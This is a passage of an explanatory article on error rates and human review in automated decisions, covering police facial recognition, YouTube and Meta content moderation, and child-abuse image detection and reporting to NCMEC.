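| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | Over 300,000 | 962 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 | 1 | Over 470,000 | Over 170 |
| British Transport Police, railway stations | Over 500,000 | 1 | Over 500,000 | None from alerts |

The railway trial had the lowest error rate per face scanned, but its only alert was false, so its error rate per alert was 100%. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the rate per alert, because the rate per face measures only how likely the system is to flag a passer-by by mistake.

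By that measure, the Met's result still looks good. If each of the 962 arrests followed a different correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% were false. That assumption may not hold exactly, because police also make arrests during deployments for other reasons. Police in Suffolk, in eastern England, recorded two arrests during a deployment that produced no alerts, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

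At these numbers, human review takes little time. Even at ten minutes per alert, 1,000 alerts would take 167 hours a year, but comparing 3 million faces with 17,000 watchlist pictures by hand would require 51 billion comparisons. Officers can also ask the person for a name or a document, whereas someone reviewing a traffic photograph usually has only the photograph.

The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, the system wrongly flagged ten people in the latest annual period. Officers spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four. But a stop can do harm even without an arrest. In February 2024, the system matched Shaun Thompson with a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

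Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court, raising concerns about discrimination and about deployments in areas with large ethnic minority populations. The High Court dismissed the case in April 2026 because it found that the revised policy placed sufficient legal limits on the police. The ruling did not establish whether the system is equally accurate for every group.

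Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the annual figures were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Ten cases are few, but the imbalance is hard to attribute to chance. If 40% of the scanned faces had belonged to Black people and the system was equally likely to flag anyone falsely, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black was about 1%. With a 50% share, it was about 5%. These calculations assume the ten errors were independent.

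The imbalance could also come partly from the watchlist. If it includes many Black people, a Black passer-by has more possible lookalikes on it, even if the program distinguishes equally well between faces in every group. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who walked past the cameras and who was on the list, and to test the program on known faces from each group. Programs from NEC and Idemia did well in tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, but Biometric Update reports that using years-old algorithms from Cognitec can lead to disproportionate differences between groups.

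Lowering the threshold for a match also produces more false alerts, and can widen the gap between groups if the program tends to give higher similarity scores to unrelated faces in one group. The Met's ten false alerts therefore reflect its present settings, and would be a poor guide for a force that lowered the threshold to make more arrests.

Facial recognition can be riskier when police use it to search stored pictures. In January 2026, such a search wrongly linked software engineer Alvi Choudhury to a burglary suspect. Police arrested him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had visually assessed the match themselves before the arrest. But a program that works well selects people who look alike, so comparing the two faces again is a weak check. Officers needed other evidence, such as where Choudhury had been at the time of the burglary.

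### Remedies for missed errors

Airports test their screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A company could test its reviewers in the same way by planting wrong alerts in the review queue. Because the company knows which alerts it planted, it can measure how many of them each reviewer misses. Planting them also makes wrong alerts less rare in the queue.

Suppose five of every 1,000 real alerts are wrong. Planting 47 more wrong ones would raise the share of errors to 5% and add less than 5% to the work. Planting 106 would raise it to 10%, but in laboratory studies people still miss many targets when 10% of items are targets. Reaching 50% would take 990 planted alerts, which would almost double the work. Planting wrong alerts is therefore a much easier way to measure a reviewer's attention than to remove the effect of rarity.

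Experiments on improving detection have had modest results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt, showing people short bursts of images with many targets and giving them feedback on their answers, helped them find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. In a review queue, that would mean rejecting more correct alerts, which may be acceptable when the alert is for a parking fine but not when it is for a gun.

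*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn and examines planted images as a possible remedy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve target detection over double screening, in which two people examine each image. Planting images is still a worthwhile way to measure performance, but a company should not assume that it makes reviewers more observant.

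Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward. An employer that planted errors among the alerts could pay reviewers for errors found as well as for alerts processed. The employer would also have to penalise needless rejections, or reviewers could earn more by rejecting everything.

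To reduce automation bias, a company can ask reviewers for their own judgement before it shows them the machine's answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this procedure to study automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, among members of the United States Military Academy and the general public. Participants classify aircraft in ten partly or fully obscured images, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then see a recommendation that supposedly comes from an AI or a human analyst. It may be wrong, and it may come with high or low confidence.

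The order of the steps shows how the advice affects people's answers. Someone who changes a correct answer after a wrong recommendation has been misled, while someone who keeps a wrong answer despite a correct recommendation has trusted the advice too little. Comparing people's responses to the AI and to the human analyst also shows whether they defer to machines in particular or to advice in general.

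Hiding the software's answer is not enough in an ordinary review queue, because a reviewer who knows that the software flagged every photograph already knows its answer. The company would also have to mix in photographs that the software had cleared, and reviewers would have to judge each one from scratch. Judging from scratch gives up any time saved by checking an answer instead of producing one, so this approach makes most sense for serious decisions and audit samples.

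The evidence for lowering caseloads is weaker than one might expect. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets, and neither did feedback on their eye movements. Extra time does little for a reviewer who has already stopped looking, but it matters more when she needs to zoom in, read the context or explain a rejection. No other remedy will work well if a quota penalises her for taking that time.

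More attentive reviewers would not have helped at Kenwood, because the three officials had already reached the right answer. The Inspector General recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The old link could also open with a notice that safety staff had cancelled the alert, so that anyone enlarging the picture would see the notice first.

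## Platforms that replaced human moderators with automated decisions

Reviewers miss errors and cost money, so a company might reasonably ask how much worse its decisions would be without them. Early evidence comes from March 2020, when YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home because of the coronavirus pandemic and let automated systems make more of the decisions. Comparisons with earlier months are imperfect, because the pandemic also changed what people posted and both companies were altering their systems at the time. The classifiers of 2020 were also much weaker than the language models that Meta (formerly Facebook) has since used to replace reviewers.

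### YouTube in 2020

YouTube's systems normally flag suspicious videos for human review. With many reviewers at home, the company let the systems remove more videos on their own, knowing that some would be harmless, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Removing only what the remaining staff had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled.

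Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals in the table, and MyJoyOnline gives the number of appeals. The reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the company overturned, comes from YouTube. The other two rows are calculated from these figures.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
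| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | About 41,000 | About 163,000 |

People appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, although the systems very probably made more mistakes in the second. A company that tracked only the appeal rate would have noticed almost nothing, while the reversal rate was much more informative.

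The 163,000 reinstated videos include only the mistakes that someone successfully appealed. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by its systems in an ordinary quarter, and in the spring of 2020 many such videos went unreviewed. If one removal in ten was wrong, YouTube removed 1.14 million harmless videos and restored one in seven of them on appeal. The real share of wrong removals is unknown, but it was probably well below the 50% reversal rate on appeal, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

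YouTube also limited the damage by assigning extra resources to appeals. It did not issue strikes, the formal warnings that count against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. The choice was defensible for child safety, where missing a harmful video can do far more damage than removing a harmless one.

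In September 2020, YouTube brought more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that machines could not be as precise as people. The article, reposted by Low (2020), describes human decisions as "more nuanced" on hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment. Those categories depend heavily on context, so a system that flags more posts will flag many by people who are quoting, reporting or joking.

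### Facebook in 2020

Facebook and Instagram let through more harmful material in some of the most serious categories because they had lost reviewers. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company had acted on less suicide and self-injury content on both platforms, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram.

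The size of the effect is uncertain. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020), Facebook acted on 1.7 million pieces of self-injury content in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. But it had acted on 5 million at the end of 2019, and the reviewers did not go home until March, so much of the decline must have had other causes.

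The recovery on Instagram is better evidence. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows that actions on self-injury rose from 277,400 in the second quarter to 1.3 million in the third, after many reviewers had resumed work. Actions on child exploitation rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million over the same period. Better detection may have contributed, but the timing fits the reviewers' return.

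Rosen explained in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that reviewers could not judge graphic material at home with other people around them. The company also uses software to apply a reviewer's decision to identical or nearly identical copies of the same content, so when a reviewer is absent, the platform can miss many more removals than she would have made by hand.

By contrast, the amount of hate speech Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million pieces in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. Its systems found 95% of the second-quarter pieces before any user reported them. Rosen attributed the increase mainly to better detection technology. He gave no error rate for the additional 12.9 million pieces, and appeals, the usual evidence of errors, were scarce because Facebook could not always offer them. Facebook did let people register disagreement, and staff reviewed those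 responses in aggregate for signs of wider problems.

Facebook also could not estimate the prevalence of nudity or of violent and graphic content that quarter, because it had prioritized removing harmful material over measuring it. Reviewers supply the labels for such estimates, so a company that cuts their number can lose both accuracy and the ability to detect that loss.

### Meta's change to language models

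Meta's current shift began with stricter conditions for automatic removal. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's January 2025 announcement that the company's filters would focus on illegal and severe content and require "much higher confidence" before taking anything down. By May, Meta was claiming that language models surpassed human performance in "select policy areas", according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). Meta was also using the models to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules.

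In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of outside reviewers "over the next few years". Companies such as Accenture had supplied those reviewers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. People would still design and evaluate the systems and play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

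In one of Meta's early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In another, it detected an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which can look harmless to a reviewer. Meta also says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could be an improvement, since a company can hardly hire enough reviewers for every small language. But covering a language is easier than judging content in it accurately, and TikTok found that its labelling model made more false positives in one large language group than in others.

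By June 2026, language models were answering about half of the requests for review at Meta, and the company aimed to raise that to 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Wallace cites. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025, so the exact pace of the change is unclear. These percentages cover only cases that would otherwise have gone to people. Older classifiers had long been deciding many others without human review.

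heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays the newspaper's report that the change should save billions of dollars and that insiders see this as its main purpose. Meta denies that and points to better quality. Insiders also complained that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that the company had too few measures of their performance, which Meta disputes.

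Meta employees repeated some of these concerns to the *Guardian* in November. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) reports that one employee described "skeleton teams", some of them cut by half or two-thirds, and had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the team no longer existed. The employees are anonymous and some may resent the layoffs, but they are well placed to know whether moderation teams still respond.

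Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. As people decide fewer cases, the company will have fewer new human decisions to train and test later models with. Slang and abuse keep changing, so old decisions will gradually become a worse guide. In 2020, YouTube said it needed human review partly to train its systems.

### Accounts disabled by mistake

From late 2025, American news stations reported complaints from users whose accounts Meta had disabled for alleged child sexual exploitation. CBS News' *More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations* describes a gym owner, an IT analyst and a teacher who all say they did nothing wrong. The teacher, Eric Cunningham, said Meta had rejected his appeal within minutes. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* reports that Meta told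 a Maryland high school student in its notice that she could not request another review.

Boston 25 News reported that a petition for a better appeals process had nearly 56,000 signatures at the end of January 2026. It had more than 60,000 by July, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. The investigation included Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception in March and refused her appeal a week later.

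Several users got their accounts back only after a journalist contacted Meta. The company told one Maryland family, "We got this wrong", after a local station asked about an account that a young woman used to show her dogs. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but she recovered her accounts only after *The New York Times* intervened. Others recovered theirs without the press, including Rachel Froio, a Massachusetts restaurant owner who followed the prompts on her screen and had her accounts back within a few days.

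These reports document that Meta wrongly disabled some accounts and that some appeals failed to correct the mistake. They cannot show how often this happens, because people can sign a petition without having been wrongly banned, and reporters naturally choose people who seem innocent. Meta has not explained the cases in enough detail for outsiders to check them.

The users are mostly inferring AI's role. Cunningham's appeal was refused so quickly that he concluded no person had considered it. He may well be right, but a hurried reviewer can also reject an appeal in a few seconds. The users also don't know what was flagged. Froio suspects a video of her staff with the words "love these kids", and Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother, suspects a family photograph with a baby. A classifier could plausibly make either mistake.

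Many of these bans also came before the March 2026 announcement, so they cannot be evidence against systems that Meta deployed later. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, made this point about the five accounts that *The New York Times* raised, which Meta's older tools had banned. The new models therefore did not make those five mistakes, but his answer confirms that automated tools were involved, and it matters little to users which program made an error if nobody corrects it.

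It is unclear whether AI or a person refused the appeals. Constantin reports that Meta said in March that AI would both judge accounts and handle appeals. But Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people. Both can be true if AI handles the early stages and only some appeals reach a person.

Rodney's case involved another kind of error. Hackers had taken over her accounts before Meta deleted them for alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the classifier may have been right about the pictures, but Meta was wrong about who was responsible. A reviewer who saw only the pictures would have confirmed the ban. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would also have needed to see the accounts' recent logins and password changes, which Meta's newer systems reportedly consider.

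### Testing Meta's figures

Meta's main reply is that its newer AI does better than people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the company as saying that in its latest tests the systems made on average "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" while finding 10% more actual violations. Roberts had given the same two figures in July.

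The claim is credible, since human reviewers make many mistakes and language models have improved quickly. It is also fairly modest. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmless. If "13% fewer mistakes" refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%. But the AI finds 990 violations where the reviewers found 900, so it removes about 1,084 posts in total, of which about 94 are harmless. The number of wrongly removed posts falls by only about 6%.

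Like Meta's overall precision, this average can hide a change for the worse. If the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% for the 1% of decisions that concern grave accusations, but fell from 10% to 8.6% for the rest, there would still be 13% fewer mistakes overall.

Outsiders would need the results for each kind of violation and each language, and the number of cases behind each result, to check the claim. They would also need to know which reviewers the AI outperformed. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but it is not clear whether the 13% refers to them or to contractors working against a quota. If the reviewers' decisions serve as the correct answers, any prejudice the AI has learned from them will count as accuracy.

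A fair test would take a random sample of cases, have both the AI and ordinary reviewers decide them, and let experts judge the results without knowing which came from whom. The standard formula gives the number of decisions needed from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at 95% confidence:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With error rates of 10% and 8.7%, *n* is about 7,900. If experts spent five minutes on each of the 15,700 or so decisions, the test would take about 1,300 hours. Repeating it in 50 languages would take about 65,000 hours, which would cost roughly a million dollars at $15 an hour. Experts would charge more than $15 an hour, but the total would still be a small fraction of the billions that Meta reportedly expects to save.

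The second figure, 10% more violations, needs another check because an AI system can find more violations by judging better or by looking at more posts. Only testing the AI system and human moderators on the same posts can distinguish these causes, and only a random sample of everything on the platform can show how many violations both still miss.

Test results also need confirming after deployment, when people start adapting their posts to avoid detection. Meta says it monitors every model continuously. Its published precision figure combines removals by AI and by reviewers. The most useful addition to its public reports would be the share of appeals decided by people that reverse the removal, given separately for each group. The test would also have to be repeated for each new model. According to heise, Meta had been using Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own Muse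 Spark. Meta did not name the model behind the figures in its statement to the *Guardian*.

### Fewer errors, but more people without a remedy

Even if Meta's figures are correct, more people could end up with a wrong decision that nobody reverses. If a platform makes *N* removals, a share *e* of them are wrong and the company later corrects a share *c* of those mistakes, the number left uncorrected is

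*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose human reviewers make a million removals with an error rate of 10%, and appeals correct 40% of the mistakes. That leaves 60,000 people without a remedy. An AI system with an error rate of 8.7% would make 87,000 mistakes instead of 100,000, but if the company also cut its appeals staff and corrected only 20% of them, 69,600 people would be left without a remedy. The AI system does more lasting harm than the reviewers if appeals correct less than 31% of its mistakes. The 13% reduction in mistakes would also disappear if the number of removals grew by 15%.

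The values of *c* are invented, and Meta has not published the real ones. The employees' accounts suggest that *c* may be falling. One employee told the *Guardian* that even people who know someone at Meta now find it much harder to reach anyone who can help. Meta says its appeals process has become faster and simpler, and Froio's experience supports this. A quick automated appeal works well when the original error was a fluke, but if the system misreads the picture the same way again, the user only gets a faster refusal.

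An employee also warned that automated systems can make mistakes at greater scale because they work faster than people. Speed alone does not add errors if the number of decisions stays the same, but one fault in an automated system can affect many accounts before anyone notices, while a careless reviewer affects only her own cases. The bug that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025 was a small example of this.

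There is weak evidence that account takedowns are becoming more common on Meta's platforms. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 takedowns in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about a sixfold increase in the monthly rate. But a monitoring group learns mainly of cases that people report to it, and more people may have heard of Repro Uncensored by 2026.

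Meta could afford to have a person check every ban for the most serious accusations before the ban takes effect. In 2025, it announced that it was removing hundreds of thousands of accounts as it introduced new child safety features, according to CBS News. Reviewing 500,000 accounts a year for ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours and cost $1.25 million at $15 an hour. Specialists at four times that wage would cost $5 million, a tiny part of Meta's revenue. Meta could hide accounts awaiting review so that abuse images don't stay online. Users such as George Dixon, the IT analyst, are asking for human review, partly because they fear that the police will also hear of the accusation.

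### Errors before the elections of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Meta wrongly suspended or restricted several political accounts, according to The New Republic's *Van Hollen Demands Answers From Zuckerberg Over No Kings Accounts* (2026). The article reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, called these errors "recurring enforcement failures". Most of them reveal little about how well AI judges posts. For example, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, because a network security system mistook a tool that was reading Instagram pages for a bot. Nobody had classified the coalition's posts as forbidden, according to Meta's explanation, quoted in The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event*.

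Ten days later, Meta suspended an account that Senate candidate Angie Nixon used to reach Latino voters. The notice cited rules on "account integrity", and the account was back by the next morning, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). *Meta Faces Election Interference Questions After Angie Nixon's Latino Instagram Is Suspended* (IBTimes UK, 2026) says it is unclear what triggered the suspension or whether a reviewer was involved.

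A dispute in Brazil may have more to do with classification. President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of his posts, and Meta blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that the electoral court required Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate, and that prosecutors said the company had not fully complied. Without a full explanation, people outside Meta can't tell whether the system misjudged the posts or failed in some other way.

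Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. That takes little staff time for a handful of accounts. Cheryl Gilson, who owns a small printing business in Massachusetts, had no such deadline. Meta suspended her accounts in 2024 after what she suspects was an attempted hack, and she was still locked out more than a year later.

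## Detecting child abuse images and reporting people to the police

The people Meta locked out lost photographs, customers and income. When a company also reports a user for child abuse images, a false positive can start a police investigation of an innocent family, and a false negative can leave a child with an abuser. When online companies become aware of suspected abuse material, American law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports on to police around the world. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and all but about 170,000 of them came from companies.

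### Matching known images

The older of the two main techniques is to look for copies of known abuse images, as Thiel did in LAION-5B. A program compares each picture's fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of digits, with the hashes of known images. With the strictest kind of hash, changing a single pixel changes the whole string. Tools such as PhotoDNA instead calculate the digits from the pattern of light and dark, so a resized or slightly altered copy has almost the same hash. These tools report a match if the two strings differ by less than a set limit.

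People do most of their work before the matching begins. NCMEC's analysts examine an image or video at least three times before they add its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list had more than 12.1 million fingerprints, and 78 companies were using it. The repeated checks are worthwhile because if a harmless family picture got onto the list, companies would flag it wherever anyone uploaded it. A few human decisions can also let companies find a huge number of copies. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC over 20 years.

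A company can catch more altered copies of known images by allowing more differences between fingerprints, but this can sharply increase false positives. Suppose each fingerprint consists of 256 zeros and ones, and the fingerprints of unrelated pictures are random. The fingerprints of two unrelated pictures then differ in about 128 places. If the program accepts up to 70 differences, about one harmless picture in 650,000 will match something on a list of 12.1 million by chance. If it accepts up to 80, about one in 90 will. Real fingerprints are not random, since many pictures share features such as a bright sky or a white page, so companies have to measure the error rate on real pictures.

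### Classifying new images

A photograph that an abuser took yesterday won't be on any list of known abuse images, but it may be the most urgent one to find because the child may still be in danger. Companies therefore also use classifiers, which estimate from a picture's content whether it shows child sexual abuse.

Judging a new image is much harder than recognising a copy of a known one. A bath photo, a medical photo and an abuse image can all show a naked child, and the difference may lie in who took the picture and why. A classifier can also mistake a young-looking adult for a child. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless picture in 100,000, at the volume of Google Photos it would flag about 60,000 a day, or 22 million a year, which is more than all the reports NCMEC received in 2025.

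Spending 30 seconds on each of those 60,000 pictures would take 500 hours a day, the work of about 70 reviewers. A large company can easily pay for that. If the company passed the pictures on unchecked and the police spent half an hour on each, the police would need 30,000 hours a day. Human review is therefore far cheaper at the company than at the police, but the company saves money by skipping it.

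### Amazon's million false reports

In 2025, Amazon scanned pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models, and automatically reported what its software detected to NCMEC without human review. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) put the number of these detections at 1,098,047. When people later reviewed them, they found that 4,376 were abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 99.6%, which were false positives.

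The precision of 0.4% is remarkable because Amazon says it was scanning for known material, the supposedly safer technique. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. The number of errors also depends on how many pictures Amazon scanned. If it scanned five billion, about as many as LAION-5B links to, a false positive rate of one in 4,600 would produce all of these errors.

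The problem seems to have been confined to the web scanning. Amazon and its subsidiaries filed about 22,000 other reports in 2025. Judging by the totals in its transparency report, Amazon counts all of them as confirmed.

Amazon's false reports probably did little harm to the people in the pictures, because the reports contained no information about a suspect or a location. But they distorted the statistics, making up about 5% of all reports to NCMEC in 2025 and more than 70% of the 1.5 million that NCMEC linked to generative AI. The 1.5 million figure is therefore a poor measure of AI-related abuse, because most of those reports resulted from one company's loose threshold.

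Amazon now has people confirm detections from the public web before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Checking all of the 2025 detections at 30 seconds each would take about 9,200 hours and, even at $60 an hour, cost about $550,000, which is very little for Amazon. The work can be distressing, but more than 99% of these pictures were harmless.

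### From NCMEC to the police

NCMEC cannot look at everything it receives either. Companies sent it 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, of which 13.9 million images and 7.3 million videos were unique. Its analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files that year, noting details such as the child's apparent age and any violence. Software applies the same labels whenever a file comes in again, so the analysts can concentrate on new material. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent, or about one in 400.

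NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for the police to act on, usually including details of the user and a possible location. It calls the others "informational", either because they lack such details or because they concern a viral image that many people have already reported. In 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the year's total of 21.3 million, so NCMEC probably counted some reports twice or included some from earlier. The categories mainly describe how useful a report is, so a referral does not mean anyone has confirmed a crime.

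About 77% of the reports concerned uploads from outside the United States. Another 1.9 million went to specific American states, where regional police units called Internet Crimes Against Children task forces handle many of them. Reading each of these for ten minutes would take about 317,000 hours a year, the full working time of about 170 officers. If one report in ten led to a 20-hour investigation, the police would need another 2,100 officers. These times are assumptions, but Meta (2026) acknowledges in its own letter to Grassley that in many countries the reports can outpace police capacity.

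Human review at the company can also affect what the police may do with an image. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an officer had needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched to known abuse material, because no Google employee had viewed those particular files. Skipping the review of known images spares employees a distressing task, but it can mean that the police have to get a warrant before they can see the evidence.

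### A father's photographs for the doctor

In August 2022, The New York Times described a case in which people did look at the flagged photographs. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom the newspaper called Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. He lost his emails, contacts and family photographs, and also his phone number, because he used Google's mobile service.

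Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account.

Google said that a person reviews such pictures after the software flags them. The company told the newspaper that paediatricians had trained its reviewers, and that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photographs. It also pointed to a video in his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Google therefore defended its decision as one that people had made.

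The case shows that human review may not be a sufficient safeguard. The picture did show a child's genitals, and a reviewer could not tell from it that the nurse had asked for it. The police reached the right conclusion because they knew much more, but they learned it by searching through the family's private information.

Google could have asked Mark for an explanation before reporting him. That would have helped him, but asking a real abuser the same question would warn them to destroy evidence. Google could more safely have a specialist review possible medical pictures, and restore an account once the police have cleared its owner. It had little reason to keep Mark's account closed after the investigation, unless it believed the police were wrong.

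The newspaper also found a father in Houston with a very similar experience. Two cases are too few to tell how common such errors are. Families have good reason not to talk about them publicly, and companies do not publish how many of the people they report turn out to be innocent.

### Meta's reports and the New Mexico trial

Meta sends far more reports than any other company, with nearly 11 million in 2025, about half the total. In the fourth quarter it sent over 2.6 million, or about 28,000 a day. Over 2 million of that quarter's reports were for photos and videos, and over 660,000 were for inappropriate contact with children.

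New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of allowing predators to reach children on Facebook and Instagram. During the trial in early 2026, the jury heard testimony that AI-generated reports from Meta were flooding investigators, and that the large number of reports did not mean children were safe. According to MLex, a legal news service, the university cybersecurity expert Brian Levine testified that Meta's platforms were recommending children to groomers while the company was sending in these reports.

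The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises similar complaints that NCMEC made in a letter to Grassley in March. Nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about online enticement and child sex trafficking had "consistency and quality issues", and the police could not pursue many of them. Meta had also sent duplicates, violent content unrelated to child abuse, and false positives from a classifier that looks for users who lie about their age. Other companies caused similar problems. TikTok routinely reported unrelated content and told NCMEC it could not say when it would fix this.

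Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff argued in court that the company had been honest about harmful material getting past its filters, and that 40,000 people at Meta were responsible for safety (Duffy, 2026, *Meta is accused of enabling child sexual exploitation*). The jury had to decide whether Meta had wilfully misled the public or knowingly designed its platforms to harm young people, so its verdict could not settle whether the company's reports were useful to the police.

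In its May letter to Grassley, Meta answers the complaints about the reports in more detail. It attributes the violent content to a fault in how it bundled files, and the duplicates to an expansion of scanning on Instagram in mid-2025. It says it has fixed both. Meta also blames NCMEC for part of the volume. The two organisations had agreed that NCMEC would not send certain low-priority reports directly to the task forces, but Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them anyway. According to Meta, correcting the error cut the number of reports reaching the task forces by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images.

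If this is right, a routing mistake caused much of the flood of reports, and better classifiers alone would not have prevented it. But the explanation comes from a company defending itself, and it does not account for the reports that were poor to begin with.

Even a correct flag can be useless to police if the report doesn't explain it. Meta's age classifier estimates a user's age from signals such as profile information and account activity, so it can identify a child who claims to be an adult. But police told Meta that its reports didn't explain why it thought the user was a minor well enough for them to get a subpoena or search warrant. Since March 2025, Meta has included the user's profile text and an explanation of the technology, and all text-based reports now contain at least 30 messages from the conversation. A judge can weigh this evidence but would find it hard to question a classifier's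 estimate alone.

Meta could afford more human review here too. Having someone spend a minute on each of the 2 million photo and video reports in a quarter would take about 33,000 hours and cost about 2 million dollars at 60 dollars an hour. Meta has promised that people will play a key role in such reports, but not that a person will look at each one.

By August 2026, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned had significantly improved their reports. Several of the problems were evidently fixable, and pressure from a Senate committee led the companies to fix them when NCMEC's own requests often had not.

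### Reports that turn out not to be criminal

European police also receive reports from NCMEC, many of which do not describe a crime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 206,000 in 2024, and just under half described nothing criminal under German law. Opponents of scanning often quote such figures as if they were the software's error rate.

Police figures on how many reports are not criminal measure something different from a classifier's error rate. A classifier is wrong if it labels a harmless picture as an abuse image. The police decide whether someone has committed an offence under their country's law, which also depends on the user's age, intent and circumstances. A report can describe a picture correctly and still not involve a crime, for example because a teenager legally shared it with a partner. American law also determines what companies must report, and it differs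 from German law. If 500 of 1,000 reports are not criminal, but the software misjudged the pictures in only 100 of those 500, its precision is 90% rather than 50%.

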